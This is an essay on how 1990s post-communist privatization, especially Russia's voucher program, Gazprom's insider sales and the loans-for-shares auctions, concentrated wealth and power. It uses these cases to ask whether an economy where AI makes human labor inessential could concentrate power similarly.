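# What rapid post-communist ownership transfers teach about power concentration in an AI economy

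## State property, private owners and the question about AI

Privatization is the transfer of state-owned companies or property to private owners. Before 1990, governments in Western Europe and Latin America had privatized some companies, usually a few dozen or a few hundred, in economies that already had plenty of private business. In the 1990s, most of the formerly communist countries moved the bulk of their productive property into private hands within a few years, and they started with very few private owners. Outcomes differed widely. Estonia and Hungary sold many of their companies to outside investors. In Russia, a small group of oligarchs, very rich business owners with significant political influence, ended up with much of the country's wealth.

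Scholars still disagree about why, and their disagreement also matters for a newer question. If AI systems came to do most of the work people are now paid to do, income would go mainly to the owners of those systems and other capital. Would the conditions that helped a few people gain so much in the 1990s then help a few people gain power again?

### State ownership in 1989

*Privatization in Eastern Europe* (Lipton and Sachs, 1990) shows how large a task privatization was. State enterprises produced 97 percent of output in Czechoslovakia in 1986, and 96 percent in the Soviet Union and 82 percent in Poland in 1985. Even in Hungary, which had tolerated some private business, they produced 65 percent in 1984. Of the Western countries listed, France had the highest share, at 16.5 percent in 1982, while the United States had little more than 1 percent.

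An owner normally has the right to decide how to use a thing, collect what it earns and sell it. Under strict central planning the state held all of these rights. A ministry supervised each enterprise, and central planners set its targets. According to the World Bank, most managers were production engineers whose superiors judged them by physical output, and profit hardly mattered because the planners moved money from profitable firms to unprofitable ones. Citizens owned all this property in theory, but they couldn't sell a share of it, draw a dividend from it or vote a manager out.

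By 1989 the ministries had lost much of their control over state enterprises. Reforming communist governments in Hungary after 1968, Poland after 1980 and the Soviet Union after 1985 had given enterprises more freedom without settling who owned them. Polish law gave elected councils of fifteen workers a say over plans and investment, and in most enterprises the council could appoint the manager. About 90 percent of Polish state enterprises had such a council, but Lipton and Sachs cite a common estimate that only about 15 percent had a fully effective one. In many of the others, the manager ran the firm with little interference from workers or officials. Soviet-era law called control without ownership "operative management". Pistor (2000) explains in *Patterns of Legal Change* that a company under this arrangement had full control of its assets but did not hold title to them, so its management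 answered to no owner.

People in these positions are insiders, meaning they already run or work in the asset being transferred, or have privileged access to it or to the officials transferring it. The best-known insiders are the red directors, Soviet-era factory and company managers who kept control after privatization.

Share markets barely existed. The region had stock exchanges in the nineteenth century, but communist governments closed them. Budapest and Ljubljana reopened theirs in 1990, Warsaw in 1991, and Prague and Bratislava only in 1993, according to Mondo Visione, a publisher on financial markets. Some company law did exist, although accounts of the period often say there was none. Pistor notes that many Central and Eastern European countries still had their prewar codes on the books, that Hungary passed a law on business associations in 1988, and that the Soviet Union and Russia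 issued decrees on joint-stock companies in 1990. But many of the new laws had serious gaps, and the old ones had gone unused for decades because there were hardly any private shareholders to invoke them.

### Ways of transferring a company

Almost nobody had the money to buy state property, though selling it was the obvious way to transfer it. *Voucher privatization* (Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, 1994) cites estimates that private wealth in Poland and Czechoslovakia came to between 1 and 10 percent of the book value of the state's assets, and that book value was artificially low. Most of that wealth belonged to black-market businessmen and former communist officials. An ordinary auction would therefore have brought low prices and a handful of unpopular buyers. The three economists had helped design the Russian program and were defending it, but the shortage of buyers is not in dispute.

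Governments answered it in different ways, and every country mixed several methods.

**Sale to outside investors.** The state sells each company as a going concern to an outside buyer, preferably one with capital and management skill. Estonia relied on this method most. It tends to produce capable owners, but officials must value every firm, negotiate every contract and check that the buyer keeps to it. Germany sold or closed 8,500 East German enterprises quickly in this way, but doing so required a huge skilled staff and huge subsidies to buyers.

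**Vouchers.** A voucher is a certificate that the state gives or sells cheaply to every citizen, who can exchange it for shares in state companies. The Czech Republic is the standard example. The program began in Czechoslovakia, which charged each participant about $35, a small fraction of the shares' value. Citizens could bid for shares themselves or hand their vouchers to an investment fund.

**Buyouts by managers and workers.** Ellerman (1993), in *Management and Employee Buy-Outs in Central and Eastern Europe*, distinguishes buyouts by top managers, by other employees, and by both together. All three are quick and politically easy because the people best placed to obstruct the transfer benefit from it. Russia's program used vouchers, but it belongs in this category because managers and workers ended up with about two-thirds of the shares.

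Under **gradual sale**, the state keeps most large companies for years, cuts their subsidies and sells them as buyers appear. Poland did this partly by design and partly because its politicians argued at length about fairness and its workers could block sales. The economist Berg found that more than two years into Poland's radical reform program, the vast majority of state enterprises had not changed owners.

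The World Bank's count of medium-size and large enterprises at the end of 1995 shows how far the four countries had diverged. Each figure is a percentage of the number of formerly state-owned firms.

| Country | Sold to outside owners | Bought by managers and workers | Vouchers | Other routes | Still in state hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 64 | 30 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Czech Republic | 32 | 0 | 22 | 37 | 10 |
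| Russia | 0 | 55 | 11 | 0 | 34 |
| Poland | 3 | 14 | 6 | 23 | 54 |

"Other routes" include the return of property to its precommunist owners, transfers to municipalities and sales through insolvency. The Czech row understates the importance of vouchers, which accounted for half of the assets by value.

### Three suspected causes of concentration

Explanations of why ownership ended up in few hands keep returning to insider access, weak institutions and speed.

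Insiders knew what a company was worth, controlled its accounts and could keep rivals out. In Poland they began to use these advantages before there was any privatization program. Changes in the law in 1988–89 allowed state firms to deal with private ones, and Lipton and Sachs describe how some managers then leased their state firm's plant and machinery, on very favorable terms, to private firms in which they had a stake. The profits then went to the private firms. Other managers granted a foreign partner a generous share of a joint venture and received an attractive job in return. Poles called this "spontaneous privatization". The general term is self-dealing, in which those who control a company profit at its expense or that of its other owners. Czechs later called their version tunneling, which *Tunnelling* (Johnson, La Porta and colleagues, 2000) defines as moving assets and profits out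 of a firm for the benefit of those who control it.

Institutions here are the laws, courts, regulators and exchanges through which owners can restrain managers and the state can restrain both. *The Gains from Privatization in Transition Economies*, a 2001 IMF paper, argues that privatization did damage where these were weak. In its model, changing title below a certain threshold of supporting reforms can make economic performance worse, because weak or absent control by private owners replaces poor control by the state. Estrin, Hanousek and colleagues review surveys which found that firms did poorly where insiders gained control and improved under outside owners such as foreign corporations or financial institutions. The surveys link the mixed overall record to slow legal reform. All this evidence concerns company performance and does not show directly who grew rich or who gained influence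 over the government.

Speed is the most contested of the three. Courts and regulators take years to build, so a fast transfer may favor whoever is already in place. Advocates of speed also worried about these insiders. Lipton and Sachs wanted rapid privatization partly because influential bureaucrats and state managers might otherwise "grab an inordinate share of the state property". Boycko and colleagues calculated that preparing and selling a few enterprises a month would take a century, and they expected managers to go on stealing in the meantime. The Hungarian economist János Kornai thought the state should look after its companies until it found better owners. Both camps expected insiders to take state property, but they disagreed about whether insiders would take more during a hasty transfer or a long wait. The answer depends on how well the state can guard its property while it waits.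 Bulgarian managers drained state companies during four years when privatization was stalled.

A related explanation starts from partial reform, where some markets are free while others stay distorted, which lets well-placed people profit from the difference. A trader with the right permit might buy fuel at a low controlled price and sell it abroad at the world price. That trader then has both a reason to oppose further reform and the money to do it.

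### Wealth and power

Wealth consists of shares, land, bonds and anything else that entitles its holder to future income. Power is the ability to set rules that others must follow. The two often go together, but post-communist countries offered many cases of one without the other. A Soviet minister could command hundreds of factories without owning any. A Russian worker with shares in the factory had a little wealth but usually no influence over the director.

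Wealth can buy power, as in state capture, where private firms use payments or influence to shape laws and rules to their own advantage. *Seize the state, seize the day*, by Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, found that firms in many transition countries had done this, with considerable harm to everyone else. *State Capture Matters* records that many scholars now also count people inside the state among the possible captors. Power can also produce wealth, when officials decide who receives an asset and at what price. Both happened to some degree in loans for shares, the Russian scheme of 1995–96 in which businessmen lent the state money against company shares and then kept the shares. Treisman's *"Loans for Shares" Revisited* (2010) agrees with the scheme's critics that its execution appeared corrupt, but rejects most of the rest of the usual account.

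The World Bank held that distributing property widely can counteract concentrated political power. This is plausible, but it does not mean that concentrated property always brings power. Boycko and colleagues observed that companies sold cheaply to a few wealthy people are attractive targets for renationalization. An owner whom the government can expropriate at will is rich but not very powerful. Evidence that a few people own most of an economy is therefore not enough to show who makes its rules.

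### The question about AI

The labor share is the part of national income that goes to people for work rather than to owners of capital. Labor is economically inessential if owners and governments could lose it without losing much output or revenue. A government could keep millions of people employed by law, but their labor would still be inessential if output would hardly fall without it. It is not settled whether AI will make human labor inessential. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) treats whether AI will replace human labor or make it more productive as a key open question.

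Work has given people bargaining power because others lose something when it stops. An employer who cannot easily replace a worker will pay more to keep that worker, up to the value of the output at risk. Workers who strike make the same threat together. Governments also depend on work, since much of their revenue comes from taxes on wages and on what wage earners buy, so they have a reason to keep the population healthy, educated and reasonably content. A rentier state, by contrast, lives on income from a resource such as oil rather than on taxing its citizens' work. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of taxing AI use, compares a future AI economy to such a state. *Embodied AI* (2025), which deals with robots, argues that employers will rely less on workers and respond less to their needs.

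Workers in the post-communist countries still had this leverage, and it affected who got what. Polish workers' councils pressed managers for higher pay, and average real wages in industry rose by 15 percent in 1988 and 12 percent in 1989. When privatization came, the law let employees buy up to 20 percent of their company's shares at a discount, a concession that Lipton and Sachs thought politically unavoidable. Some of this strength came from the councils' legal powers and citizens' new votes rather than from the value of the work. Boycko and colleagues stress that a government facing elections had to offer something to the whole population as well as to the people inside the factories. Votes and legal rights would not disappear as soon as labor became inessential, but it is harder to say whether they would hold up for long without economic leverage behind them.

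Post-communist states transferred their industry to private owners, but no state is now doing this to make way for AI. Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), expect ordinary market incentives to drive the change, as investors put their money into businesses that can grow without hiring. Income would then move from workers to people who already own AI and other capital, even if no company changed hands. Suppose, for illustration, that the richest tenth of a country owns 70 percent of its capital and earns 30 percent of its wages, and that the labor share of national income is 60 percent. That tenth receives 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 70 = 46 percent of national income. If the labor share falls to 20 percent and nobody buys or sells anything, it receives 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 70 = 62 percent.

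Post-communist governments owned the property they were handing out, so they could give every citizen a voucher or every worker a discount. A government that wanted to spread ownership of AI capital in the same way would first have to tax its current owners, buy it from them or seize it.

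## How Russia's state companies changed hands, 1992–1996

When the Russian government began to plan privatization in late 1991, it legally owned nearly all of the country's industry but controlled little of it. The reforms of the 1980s had weakened the ministries, which lost most of their remaining control when the central supply system broke down. *Privatization in Russia* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1994) describes how managers, workers and local governments gained power as a result. Managers had the personal contacts that a factory needed to barter for supplies. Workers could strike, and in many firms they had voted to replace the manager with a more sympathetic one. Local governments could cut off the electricity. Any of these groups could stall a sale that offered it nothing. For example, while Fiat was negotiating to buy a third of the carmaker VAZ for between $1 billion and $2.5 billion,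 the workers wrote to President Boris Yeltsin and the Italian prime minister to demand 51 percent of the shares for themselves first.

Shleifer and Vishny concluded that the government would have to pay these groups to give up their claims. Anatoly Chubais, who took charge of the State Property Committee in October 1991, ran privatization on that principle.

### The voucher program

A June 1992 decree required large and medium-size state companies to register as joint-stock companies, with the state holding all the shares at first. Textile, food and furniture companies then had to privatize. Most natural resource and defense companies could privatize only with the agreement of the whole government, which was largely hostile to reform, so politicians kept control of much of the most valuable property.

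Between October 1992 and January 1993, every citizen could collect a voucher from a local savings bank for 25 rubles, about five US cents. Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1993) report in *Privatizing Russia* that citizens collected almost 97 percent of the vouchers. Each had a face value of 10,000 rubles, and holders could sell it instead of investing it.

Managers and workers had first claim on a company's shares, however. Before the auction, the workers voted on how many shares these insiders would get. The law gave them three options, and the last column shows how often they had picked each one by July 1993.

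| Option | What insiders received | Companies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Minority stake | 25 percent free to workers, without votes; 5 percent to top managers at a nominal price; another 10 percent to both at a discount | 21.0 |
| Majority stake | 51 percent to workers and managers together, with votes, at 1.7 times book value; another 5 percent cheaply | 77.8 |
| Managers' stake | Up to 40 percent to managers at very low prices, if they promised to keep the company out of bankruptcy | 1.3 |

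The majority stake was popular because it kept outsiders from taking control, and it was also cheap. The price was based on the company's book value in July 1992, which high inflation soon made tiny in real terms. Insiders could pay with vouchers or even with the company's own retained earnings. Workers settled for the minority stake mostly where the company had too much equipment for them to afford half of it, or where managers were on bad terms with them and feared giving them votes. Most managers didn't have this fear because their workers usually voted with them, sometimes under formal trust arrangements. In several takeover attempts, those votes saved the manager's job.

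Up to 30 percent of a typical company then went to a voucher auction. Most bidders handed in their vouchers and took however many shares these bought at the price that cleared the auction. If a company offered 10,000 shares and people submitted 5,000 vouchers, each voucher bought two shares.

These auctions valued the whole of Russian industry at about $5 billion, roughly as much as one large American company. By the end of June 1993, buyers had paid some 15 million vouchers for about 3 percent of its equity. Vouchers traded at less than $10 each, so that equity had sold for at most $150 million. ZIL, a truck and limousine maker with more than 100,000 employees and a large piece of Moscow real estate, was valued at $16 million. Boycko and colleagues argued that old machinery explained only part of the low prices. Money was available, since Russians had moved perhaps $15 billion abroad in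 1992 and foreigners were free to bid. They argued that prices were low because bidders expected workers, managers and the government to take about 99 percent of the companies' value before outside shareholders received any of it.

A share was therefore worth far more to someone who could take from the company. Managers bought extra shares at the auctions and from their workers, sometimes with loans from the company. The managers of one Moscow hotel disguised its name at auction, apparently to keep other bidders away, but the hotel still fetched one of the highest prices in the country.

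By the time the program ended in mid-1994, 16,500 companies had offered shares at voucher auctions, according to *Residual Divestiture Following Mass Privatization* (Radygin 1996). About 40 million Russians held shares in a company or an investment fund. Two surveys from 1993, by Joseph Blasi and Katharina Pistor, covered ownership in 55 companies. Insiders owned an average of 70 percent of the shares in Blasi's sample and 61 percent in Pistor's. Outsiders owned 14 and 19 percent, and the state still held 16 and 19 percent. The samples were small and relied on managers' answers, but Radygin gives similar averages for the spring of 1994: 60 to 65 percent for insiders, 18 to 22 percent for outsiders and at most 17 percent for the state.

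Estimates of the managers' own holdings vary more. Blasi's survey put them at 17 percent of the average company. Aslund (2010), who advised the government during the privatization, recalls in *Let's Get Privatization Right This Time Around* that managers held a fifth of the shares in the big companies. NCEO (1995), an American organization that promotes employee ownership, says that by June 1995 Blasi was reporting that managers rarely held more than 10 percent. By any of these estimates, ordinary workers owned much more of Russian industry than their managers did, but each worker's holding was small, and the managers could usually count on the workers' votes.

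### How Gazprom's managers bought into Gazprom

The managers of Gazprom, the natural gas monopoly, ran much of its privatization. Viktor Chernomyrdin, the last Soviet gas minister, had combined the industry's plants and pipelines into Gazprom. He then became prime minister and oversaw its sale, while his former deputy Rem Vyakhirev ran the company.

According to Treisman, 58.9 percent of Gazprom's shares changed hands for vouchers in three ways. Workers received 15 percent of all shares, and Gazprom sold 33.9 percent at voucher auctions it organized in different regions. The company took the remaining 10 percent in return for vouchers and later sold these shares very cheaply to affiliated firms. A Russian newspaper reported that relatives and associates of top Gazprom executives owned most of those firms.

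The regional auctions were not very open either. Euromoney's *Colossus on the road to market* (1997) cites an estimate that about 30 percent of Gazprom passed through closed auctions to organizations approved by management. Prices also varied widely by region. *How privatization changed the Soviet economy 30 years ago*, an article from the state-funded outlet Gateway to Russia, reports that one voucher bought 6,000 Gazprom shares in the Perm region, 300 in the region around Moscow and 30 in Moscow itself. A bidder who knew to go to Perm and could get into the auction there received 200 times as many shares per voucher as a bidder in Moscow.

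After distributing the shares, Gazprom's managers made sure that nobody could use them against management. Until 1996, every trade in the shares required the managers' written approval. Vyakhirev also signed a secret trust agreement with Deputy Prime Minister Oleg Soskovets that let management vote the state's 40 percent until a reformist minister voided it in 1997. Another rule required a unanimous board vote to replace the chief executive, so Vyakhirev, who held that post and sat on the board, could block his own removal.

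Gazprom's market value was $4.3 billion in October 1995, which made the shares exchanged for vouchers worth $2.5 billion. Managers and workers received at least $1 billion of those shares. Both figures are probably too low, because the managers were holding down the share price. Two years later, Euromoney valued the company at $16 billion, when the Russian market was much stronger but trading was under new restrictions.

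### Loans for shares

By 1995 the vouchers had expired and the government wanted cash. Its budget for the year counted on about $1.9 billion from privatization, but by September it had raised only $36 million. The Duma, the lower house of parliament, had also banned the sale of state shares in oil companies. At a cabinet meeting in March, the banker Vladimir Potanin had proposed that the government borrow against its shares, which would bring in money without formally being a sale. The scheme had three steps.

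1. The state auctioned the right to lend it money against a block of shares in a company. The winner lent the sum it had bid and managed the shares for the time being.
2. The government had until September 1996 to repay the loan and take the shares back.
3. If it didn't, the lender could auction the shares, recover the loan from the proceeds and keep 30 percent of any gain. The other 70 percent went to the state.

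The Moscow Times' *Loans-for-Shares Could Prove Risky*, a column published before the first auction, pointed out the weakness in this. Suppose a bank lends $100 million against shares that turn out to be worth $200 million. If it sells them openly, it recovers its $100 million and earns another $30 million, leaving interest aside, and the state receives a further $70 million. But the bank can also sell the shares for $100 million to a company it owns. The company then has the shares for half their value, and the state receives nothing beyond the original loan. The columnist thought lenders would do this unless the government kept the final auctions open and fair.

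More than 40 companies were on the original list. According to Treisman, the managers of most of them got their companies excluded, which suggests that red directors still had influence. Chernomyrdin gave reporters a more innocent explanation in December 1995, saying that the government had removed defense and aviation firms whenever it had the slightest doubt. Sixteen companies remained, and four of those attracted no bids.

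The first auction took place on November 3, 1995, in the Siberian oil town of Surgut. The collateral was 40 percent of Surgutneftegaz, the country's fifth-largest oil company. The local airport was closed that day, allegedly by arrangement with the company, so bidders could not fly in from Moscow. The state oil company Rosneft applied, but the organizers refused its bid on the pretext that it had filled in its bank guarantees incorrectly, as Poussenkova (2006) recounts in *Rosneft as a Mirror of Russia's Evolution*. That left two bidders, and Surgutneftegaz's own pension fund won. The managers had used their employees' retirement money to secure their hold on the company.

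In Moscow the banks followed a similar routine. Mikhail Khodorkovsky's bank, Menatep, organized the auction for 45 percent of the oil company Yukos and was the main backer of the winning bidder, a little-known firm called Laguna. Laguna bid $159 million and its only rival bid $150.1 million, against a minimum of $150 million. The Moscow Times' *Banks Buy Control of 2 Leading Oil Firms* reported that the same three banks had guaranteed both bids. On the same day Laguna bought another 33 percent of Yukos in a linked sale. Three weeks later, at the auction for the oil company Sibneft, the winner and the loser had each guaranteed the other's bid, and the two bids differed by $200,000. The organizers turned away another large bank, Inkombank, saying it had applied 24 minutes late, which the bank denied. Foreigners could not take part, according to The Moscow Times' *Auctions End on Contentious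 Note*.

Alfred Kokh, who headed the State Property Committee by then, made little claim that these auctions were competitive. "I don't think competition is an end in itself," he said in The Moscow Times' *Auction Chief*. He said his aim was to raise money, and he claimed that the excluded banks didn't have any. Treisman agrees that there were real doubts about whether some of them could have paid. But more than once a disqualified bidder tore open his envelope in public and revealed an offer tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars higher than the winner's. If the government wanted to raise money, it could at least have checked whether those bidders could pay.

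The government never repaid the loans. Euromoney's *The communist spectre*, written just after the auctions, said nobody in Russia expected it to, and the 1996 budget set aside no money for repayment. In most cases the lenders then sold the shares to themselves at auctions with little or no competition.

Treisman still finds it puzzling that the government didn't redeem the shares. The timing had given the lenders a strong interest in Yeltsin's reelection in the summer of 1996, since a Communist president would probably have canceled the deals before they could sell the shares. But once Yeltsin had won, the government owed them nothing more. Some of the shares had risen a lot, so it could have raised the $800 million, redeemed them and resold them at a profit. Instead it made Potanin a deputy prime minister. Treisman found no concrete allegation of a bribe. Yeltsin needed heart surgery, and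 Treisman guesses that ministers were too busy keeping him alive to start a fight with the country's richest bankers. He may be right, but the gap in the budget suggests that the government had given up on repayment well before Yeltsin fell ill that summer.

### What the shares were worth

Treisman's figures for all twelve companies follow, in millions of dollars. The discount compares what the state finally received with the stock-market value of the same shares in October 1995. A dash means he had no information.

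| Company | Winner | Stake (%) | Loan | State received | Market value | Discount (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norilsk Nickel | Oligarch | 38 | 170.1 | 230.2 | 263.6 | 13 |
| Yukos | Oligarch | 45 | 159.0 | 159.8 | 290.5 | 45 |
| Sidanko | Oligarch | 51 | 130.0 | 130.0 | – | – |
| Sibneft | Oligarch | 51 | 100.1 | 107.3 | 128.1 | 16 |
| Novolipetsk Metal | Oligarch | 14.8 | 31.0 | 31.0 | 31.6 | 2 |
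| Northwest Shipping | Oligarch | 25.5 | 6.1 | – | 8.4 | – |
| Murmansk Shipping | Oligarch | 49 | 4.1 | – | 10.9 | – |
| Surgutneftegaz | Own managers | 40 | 88.3 | 88.3 | 288.3 | 69 |
| LUKoil | Own managers | 5 | 35.0 | 41.0 | 383.0 | 89 |
| Novorossiysk Shipping | Own managers | 45 | 22.7 | – | 38.1 | – |
| Nafta-Moskva | Own managers | 15 | 20.0 | – | – | – |
| Mechel | Other | 15 | 13.3 | – | 2.5 | – |

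The loans came to about $800 million. Treisman estimates the market value of all the stakes at $1.5–1.9 billion, allowing for the two companies without a share price. That was 8 to 10 percent of the Russian stock market at the time. For the five largest stakes with full data, the discount ranged from 13 percent for Norilsk Nickel to 89 percent for LUKoil.

The largest discounts went to red directors. The managers of LUKoil and Surgutneftegaz paid $542 million less than the market price for shares in their companies. Khodorkovsky, Potanin and Boris Berezovsky, the main figure behind the Sibneft purchase, paid $185 million less for Yukos, Norilsk Nickel and Sibneft combined. The managers' figure leaves out $227 million of Surgutneftegaz's tax debts that the winner there also had to pay off. But the discount on the LUKoil shares alone was $342 million, more than the three oligarchs' combined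 discount. At the share prices of August and September 1996, when the government could still have redeemed its shares, the discounts were about $1 billion for the managers and $350 million for the three oligarchs.

The bankers were also buying control, which a discount doesn't measure. LUKoil's managers already ran their company and bought another 5 percent of it. The three bankers were outsiders who bought blocks of 38 to 51 percent and then used them to force out the old management.

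Critics of the scheme usually estimate a much larger giveaway because they measure value differently, and some start from the oil in the ground. Reporters noted at the time that Yukos and Sidanko each had reserves on the scale of Exxon's. Sibneft may have had up to 7 billion barrels, and at that figure the $107 million the state received for 51 percent of it works out at about 3 cents a barrel. This method assumes that a barrel in Siberia was as secure and profitable as one belonging to a Western company. Yukos had debts of about $3 billion by Khodorkovsky's account, which was not neutral, and Chechen gangsters were selling the output of its main production unit. The financier George Soros reportedly told Berezovsky's associate that the Sibneft shares were worthless because the Communists would win the election and cancel the sale.

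Others compare the auction prices with the companies' later value. By 1997 Yukos and Sibneft each had a market value of nearly $3 billion, many times what the winning bids implied. But in 1995 nobody could be sure that Yeltsin would win re-election or that share prices would rise, and the comparison depends heavily on which later date one picks. At the end of 1999, after Russia's financial crisis, all of Yukos was worth $235 million, down from $646 million in October 1995. Treisman also calculates that $150 million spread across the Russian stock market in November 1995 would have grown to $5.2 billion by May 2008. Much of the oligarchs' later wealth therefore came from holding Russian shares through a boom.

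Treisman's own measure, the share price in October 1995, avoids hindsight and takes account of debts and political risk. But it assumes that shares in a block large enough to run the company were worth the same as the few shares traded on a small market, which is doubtful. Ordinary shareholders in Russia paid less because they expected insiders to rob them, while the buyer of 45 or 51 percent could expect to become the insider. Radygin wrote in 1996 that the state needed a separate way of valuing controlling stakes because they were worth more. The discounts calculated from market prices for Yukos, Sibneft and Norilsk Nickel are therefore best read as minimums, though nobody can say how much larger the real discounts were.

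The same problem weakens Treisman's defense that such discounts were normal. He cites studies in which governments sold shares at an average of 34 percent below the market price, and 57 percent below in Malaysia. But those were mostly public offerings, where the discount went to whoever subscribed, while in loans for shares it went to a buyer the organizers had picked in advance.

### Did seven bankers own half the economy?

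In 1996 Berezovsky told the *Financial Times* that he and six other bankers controlled half of the Russian economy. The true share was far smaller, though both admirers and enemies of the seven repeated his figure for years. Treisman added up the 1996 revenues of their main industrial companies, counting the loans-for-shares companies as if the bankers already controlled them fully, and got about 6 percent of GDP. This overstates their share, because revenue includes the cost of supplies and GDP does not. Adding their banks, television companies and shipping lines would probably leave the total below 10 percent. If the oil companies were booking part of their income through separate trading firms, it might conceivably reach 15 percent.

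Only three of the seven won anything in loans for shares, and two of the others complained angrily about being left out. The scheme does not explain most of Russia's later fortunes either. *Forbes* counted 87 Russian billionaires in 2008, and only eight of them had any connection to the auctions. Three of those eight were already running LUKoil and Surgutneftegaz before the bidding began.

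## The case for privatizing fast

Russia's reformers knew that their program gave managers and workers a great deal. They argued that these insiders were already taking state assets, and that more years of state ownership would harm the country more than a flawed transfer. Boycko and colleagues made this case in 1993, when companies had barely begun to change and any judgment of the results was still a forecast.

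### Theft from state companies

From May 1988, Soviet law allowed cooperatives, which were private firms in all but name. Aslund recalls that managers of state companies set up their own cooperatives and gradually moved the companies' assets into them. The managers didn't know how long they would keep their positions, so they risked losing whatever they left in the state company. A leasing program also let them buy the company itself, making the same person both seller and buyer. Johnson's *Spontaneous Privatization in the Soviet Union* describes managers acquiring rights that had belonged to ministries, planners and the Communist Party. The laws were vague, and the government was too paralyzed to stop the managers.

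A government that waited under these conditions was losing its property, so Boycko and colleagues thought speed mattered especially in Russia. Treisman adds that future buyers had a motive to steal more while they waited, because both oligarchs and red directors used money taken from state-controlled companies to buy shares when the state sold them. A longer wait would have given them more time to steal.

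Privatizing a company doesn't necessarily stop its managers from stealing from it. A manager who owns 17 percent of a company and diverts a dollar from it gains the dollar and loses 17 cents as a shareholder. Someone who owns 80 percent loses 80 cents, and might not find the remaining 20 worth the trouble and risk. The voucher program left most managers with stakes much closer to 17 percent than to 80, and Boycko and colleagues expected them to keep selling assets to their own private businesses. Treisman cites Gazprom, whose managers faced accusations of diverting assets in the 1990s, as evidence that the worst theft took place where the state kept a large stake. But private holders had owned most of Gazprom since the voucher sales, so it is just as good an example of a quick transfer to insiders that failed to stop the theft.

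### Why politicians want unneeded workers

The reformers' second argument, as Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny made it, was that politicians used state companies mostly to win votes or avoid riots. Economists had often justified these companies as a remedy for monopoly or pollution. Shleifer and Vishny's *Politicians and Firms* mentions an Italian state steel plant near Naples that employed people but never produced anything. It also reports that the entire staff of Greek state companies changed when the opposition won an election. Soviet leaders had insisted on full employment because they feared unrest.

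Their model describes a bargain between a politician, who wants a company to employ people it doesn't need, and a manager, who wants money. The politician can offer a subsidy from the Treasury. The manager can offer jobs, or a bribe. Taxpayers bear much of the cost and take no part in the bargaining. Each side tries to increase its own total:

- Politician: B(L) − C(T) + b
- Manager: aπ + T − wL − b

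Here L is the number of unneeded workers, w the wage of each, and B(L) the political benefit of employing them. T is the subsidy minus what the Treasury gets back as part-owner, and C(T) is the political trouble it causes. C(T) is generally smaller than T because the politician is spending other people's money. The company's profit before it hires the extra workers is π, and a is the share of it belonging to the manager and other private shareholders, whom the model treats as one person. The bribe is b.

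In this model, ownership combines a claim on a company's profits with control, which is the right to decide how many people the company employs. A government can transfer either without the other. It transfers only control when it registers a state company as a joint-stock company under its own management. It transfers only the claim on profits when it sells the shares but continues to dictate employment through regulation.

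The model starts by assuming that politicians and managers can bribe each other freely. Ownership then affects the size of the bribe but not how the company behaves, which weakens the case for privatization. Whether the company is public or private, the two sides will add workers until the political benefit of one more equals the wage, and draw subsidies until another dollar causes the politician a dollar's worth of trouble. Shleifer and Vishny consider limited corruption more realistic, because no court will enforce a bribe and a politician who has taken one can make the same demand again.

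In the model, if bribes are impossible, giving managers control reduces unneeded jobs but raises subsidies, because the politician must now pay for hiring he could previously order. Subsidies rose for this reason in Russia in the late 1980s. Privatizing without deregulating, which sells the profits but leaves the politician in control, makes matters worse because he can still order the company to hire, and private owners now bear more of the cost.

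In the basic model, private ownership adds nothing once managers are already in control. Shleifer and Vishny get a different result by assuming that a government can't openly subsidize a very profitable company without causing a scandal, a limit they call the "decency constraint". Suppose a company earns $1 million a year and a politician wants it to keep 100 unneeded workers, who cost $200,000. A manager with no share of the profits loses nothing by agreeing. An owner with 80 percent of the shares loses $160,000 and will want compensation. The politician can't openly provide it, so the owner lets the workers go. If the company is losing money, however, the politician can present a subsidy as a way to save jobs, and the workers stay. The model therefore predicts that privatization will change profitable companies more than failing ones.

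Boycko and colleagues gave two further reasons to expect less interference. Governments abolish the ministries that supervised the companies, and the new owners pay taxes, which gives them a reason to oppose politicians who spend freely. But Boycko and colleagues warned that none of this would work while politicians had plenty of money to offer. In 1992 subsidies from the Russian budget came to 21.6 percent of GDP, most of it for enterprises, and the central bank gave enterprises credits worth another 21 percent. The bank did not distinguish between state and private companies. A senior official, asked whether the bank would always rescue a firm that was about to shut down, said it would lend well before that point.

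Poland had much tighter budgets, and many of its state companies had started to restructure under competition and stricter banks without changing owners. Boycko and colleagues cite this evidence themselves, though it weakens the case for haste because it means a government could get some of the benefits first and sell later. They answer that Russian politicians had too much money and too many ways to influence companies for the Polish approach to work. That was probably true in 1993, but it is an argument about Russia's budget and central bank as much as about who owned its companies.

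### A short chance to act

The reformers did not expect to stay in office long. Boycko and colleagues argued that a slow program would win them little support because it would give voters little, and that adding deliberate delays to the natural ones would stop the program. Vouchers helped because they were hard to take back. According to Boycko and colleagues, a less reformist government came to power in January 1993 but could not halt the program, because doing so would have made everyone's vouchers worthless.

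Jeffrey Sachs, who had also advised on the program, defended the same priorities in a comment published with Boycko and colleagues' 1993 paper, recalling that they had all argued for "speed above perfection". Elsewhere, political change had removed many of the old managers. Anticommunist trade unions forced them out in Poland in 1990, and the Czechoslovak government dismissed them in 1991. Russia held no national elections between the coup attempt of August 1991 and December 1993. Its reformers had to get their program past the old managers, who still ran the factories and whose allies controlled parliament.

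This explains some of the concessions. The greatest threat at the time seemed to come from groups in parliament that wanted workers to own everything. The reformers won these groups over by offering workers a large stake, then used their support to defeat the managers' lobby. The managers' biggest gain was that the program, unlike the Czech one, didn't force a large outside shareholder on them. Officials in the Moscow ministries got nothing and fought privatization at every step.

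There is some evidence that the program was popular. Polls for the privatization agency showed more than 60 percent of Russians in favor. In April 1993 Russians voted in a referendum on Yeltsin and his economic reforms, and Boycko and colleagues compared the results by region, allowing for income and the size of the urban population. Among regions with substantial privatization, those that had sold more gave Yeltsin and the reforms more support. As the three economists acknowledged, reform-minded regions may simply have been more likely both to privatize and to vote for reform. The relationship was also weaker when they included regions that had sold nothing.

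Stanley Fischer, the other commentator, agreed that Russia should not have waited for a perfect scheme. But he noticed that whenever the three economists were uncomfortable with part of the program, such as the majority stake for insiders, they blamed politics. He wrote that there was presumably more than one way to satisfy parliament, and he wanted to know what else they had considered. Without knowing the alternatives, it is hard to tell whether the reformers conceded much more than they needed to for the insiders' consent.

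### Oil companies under different owners

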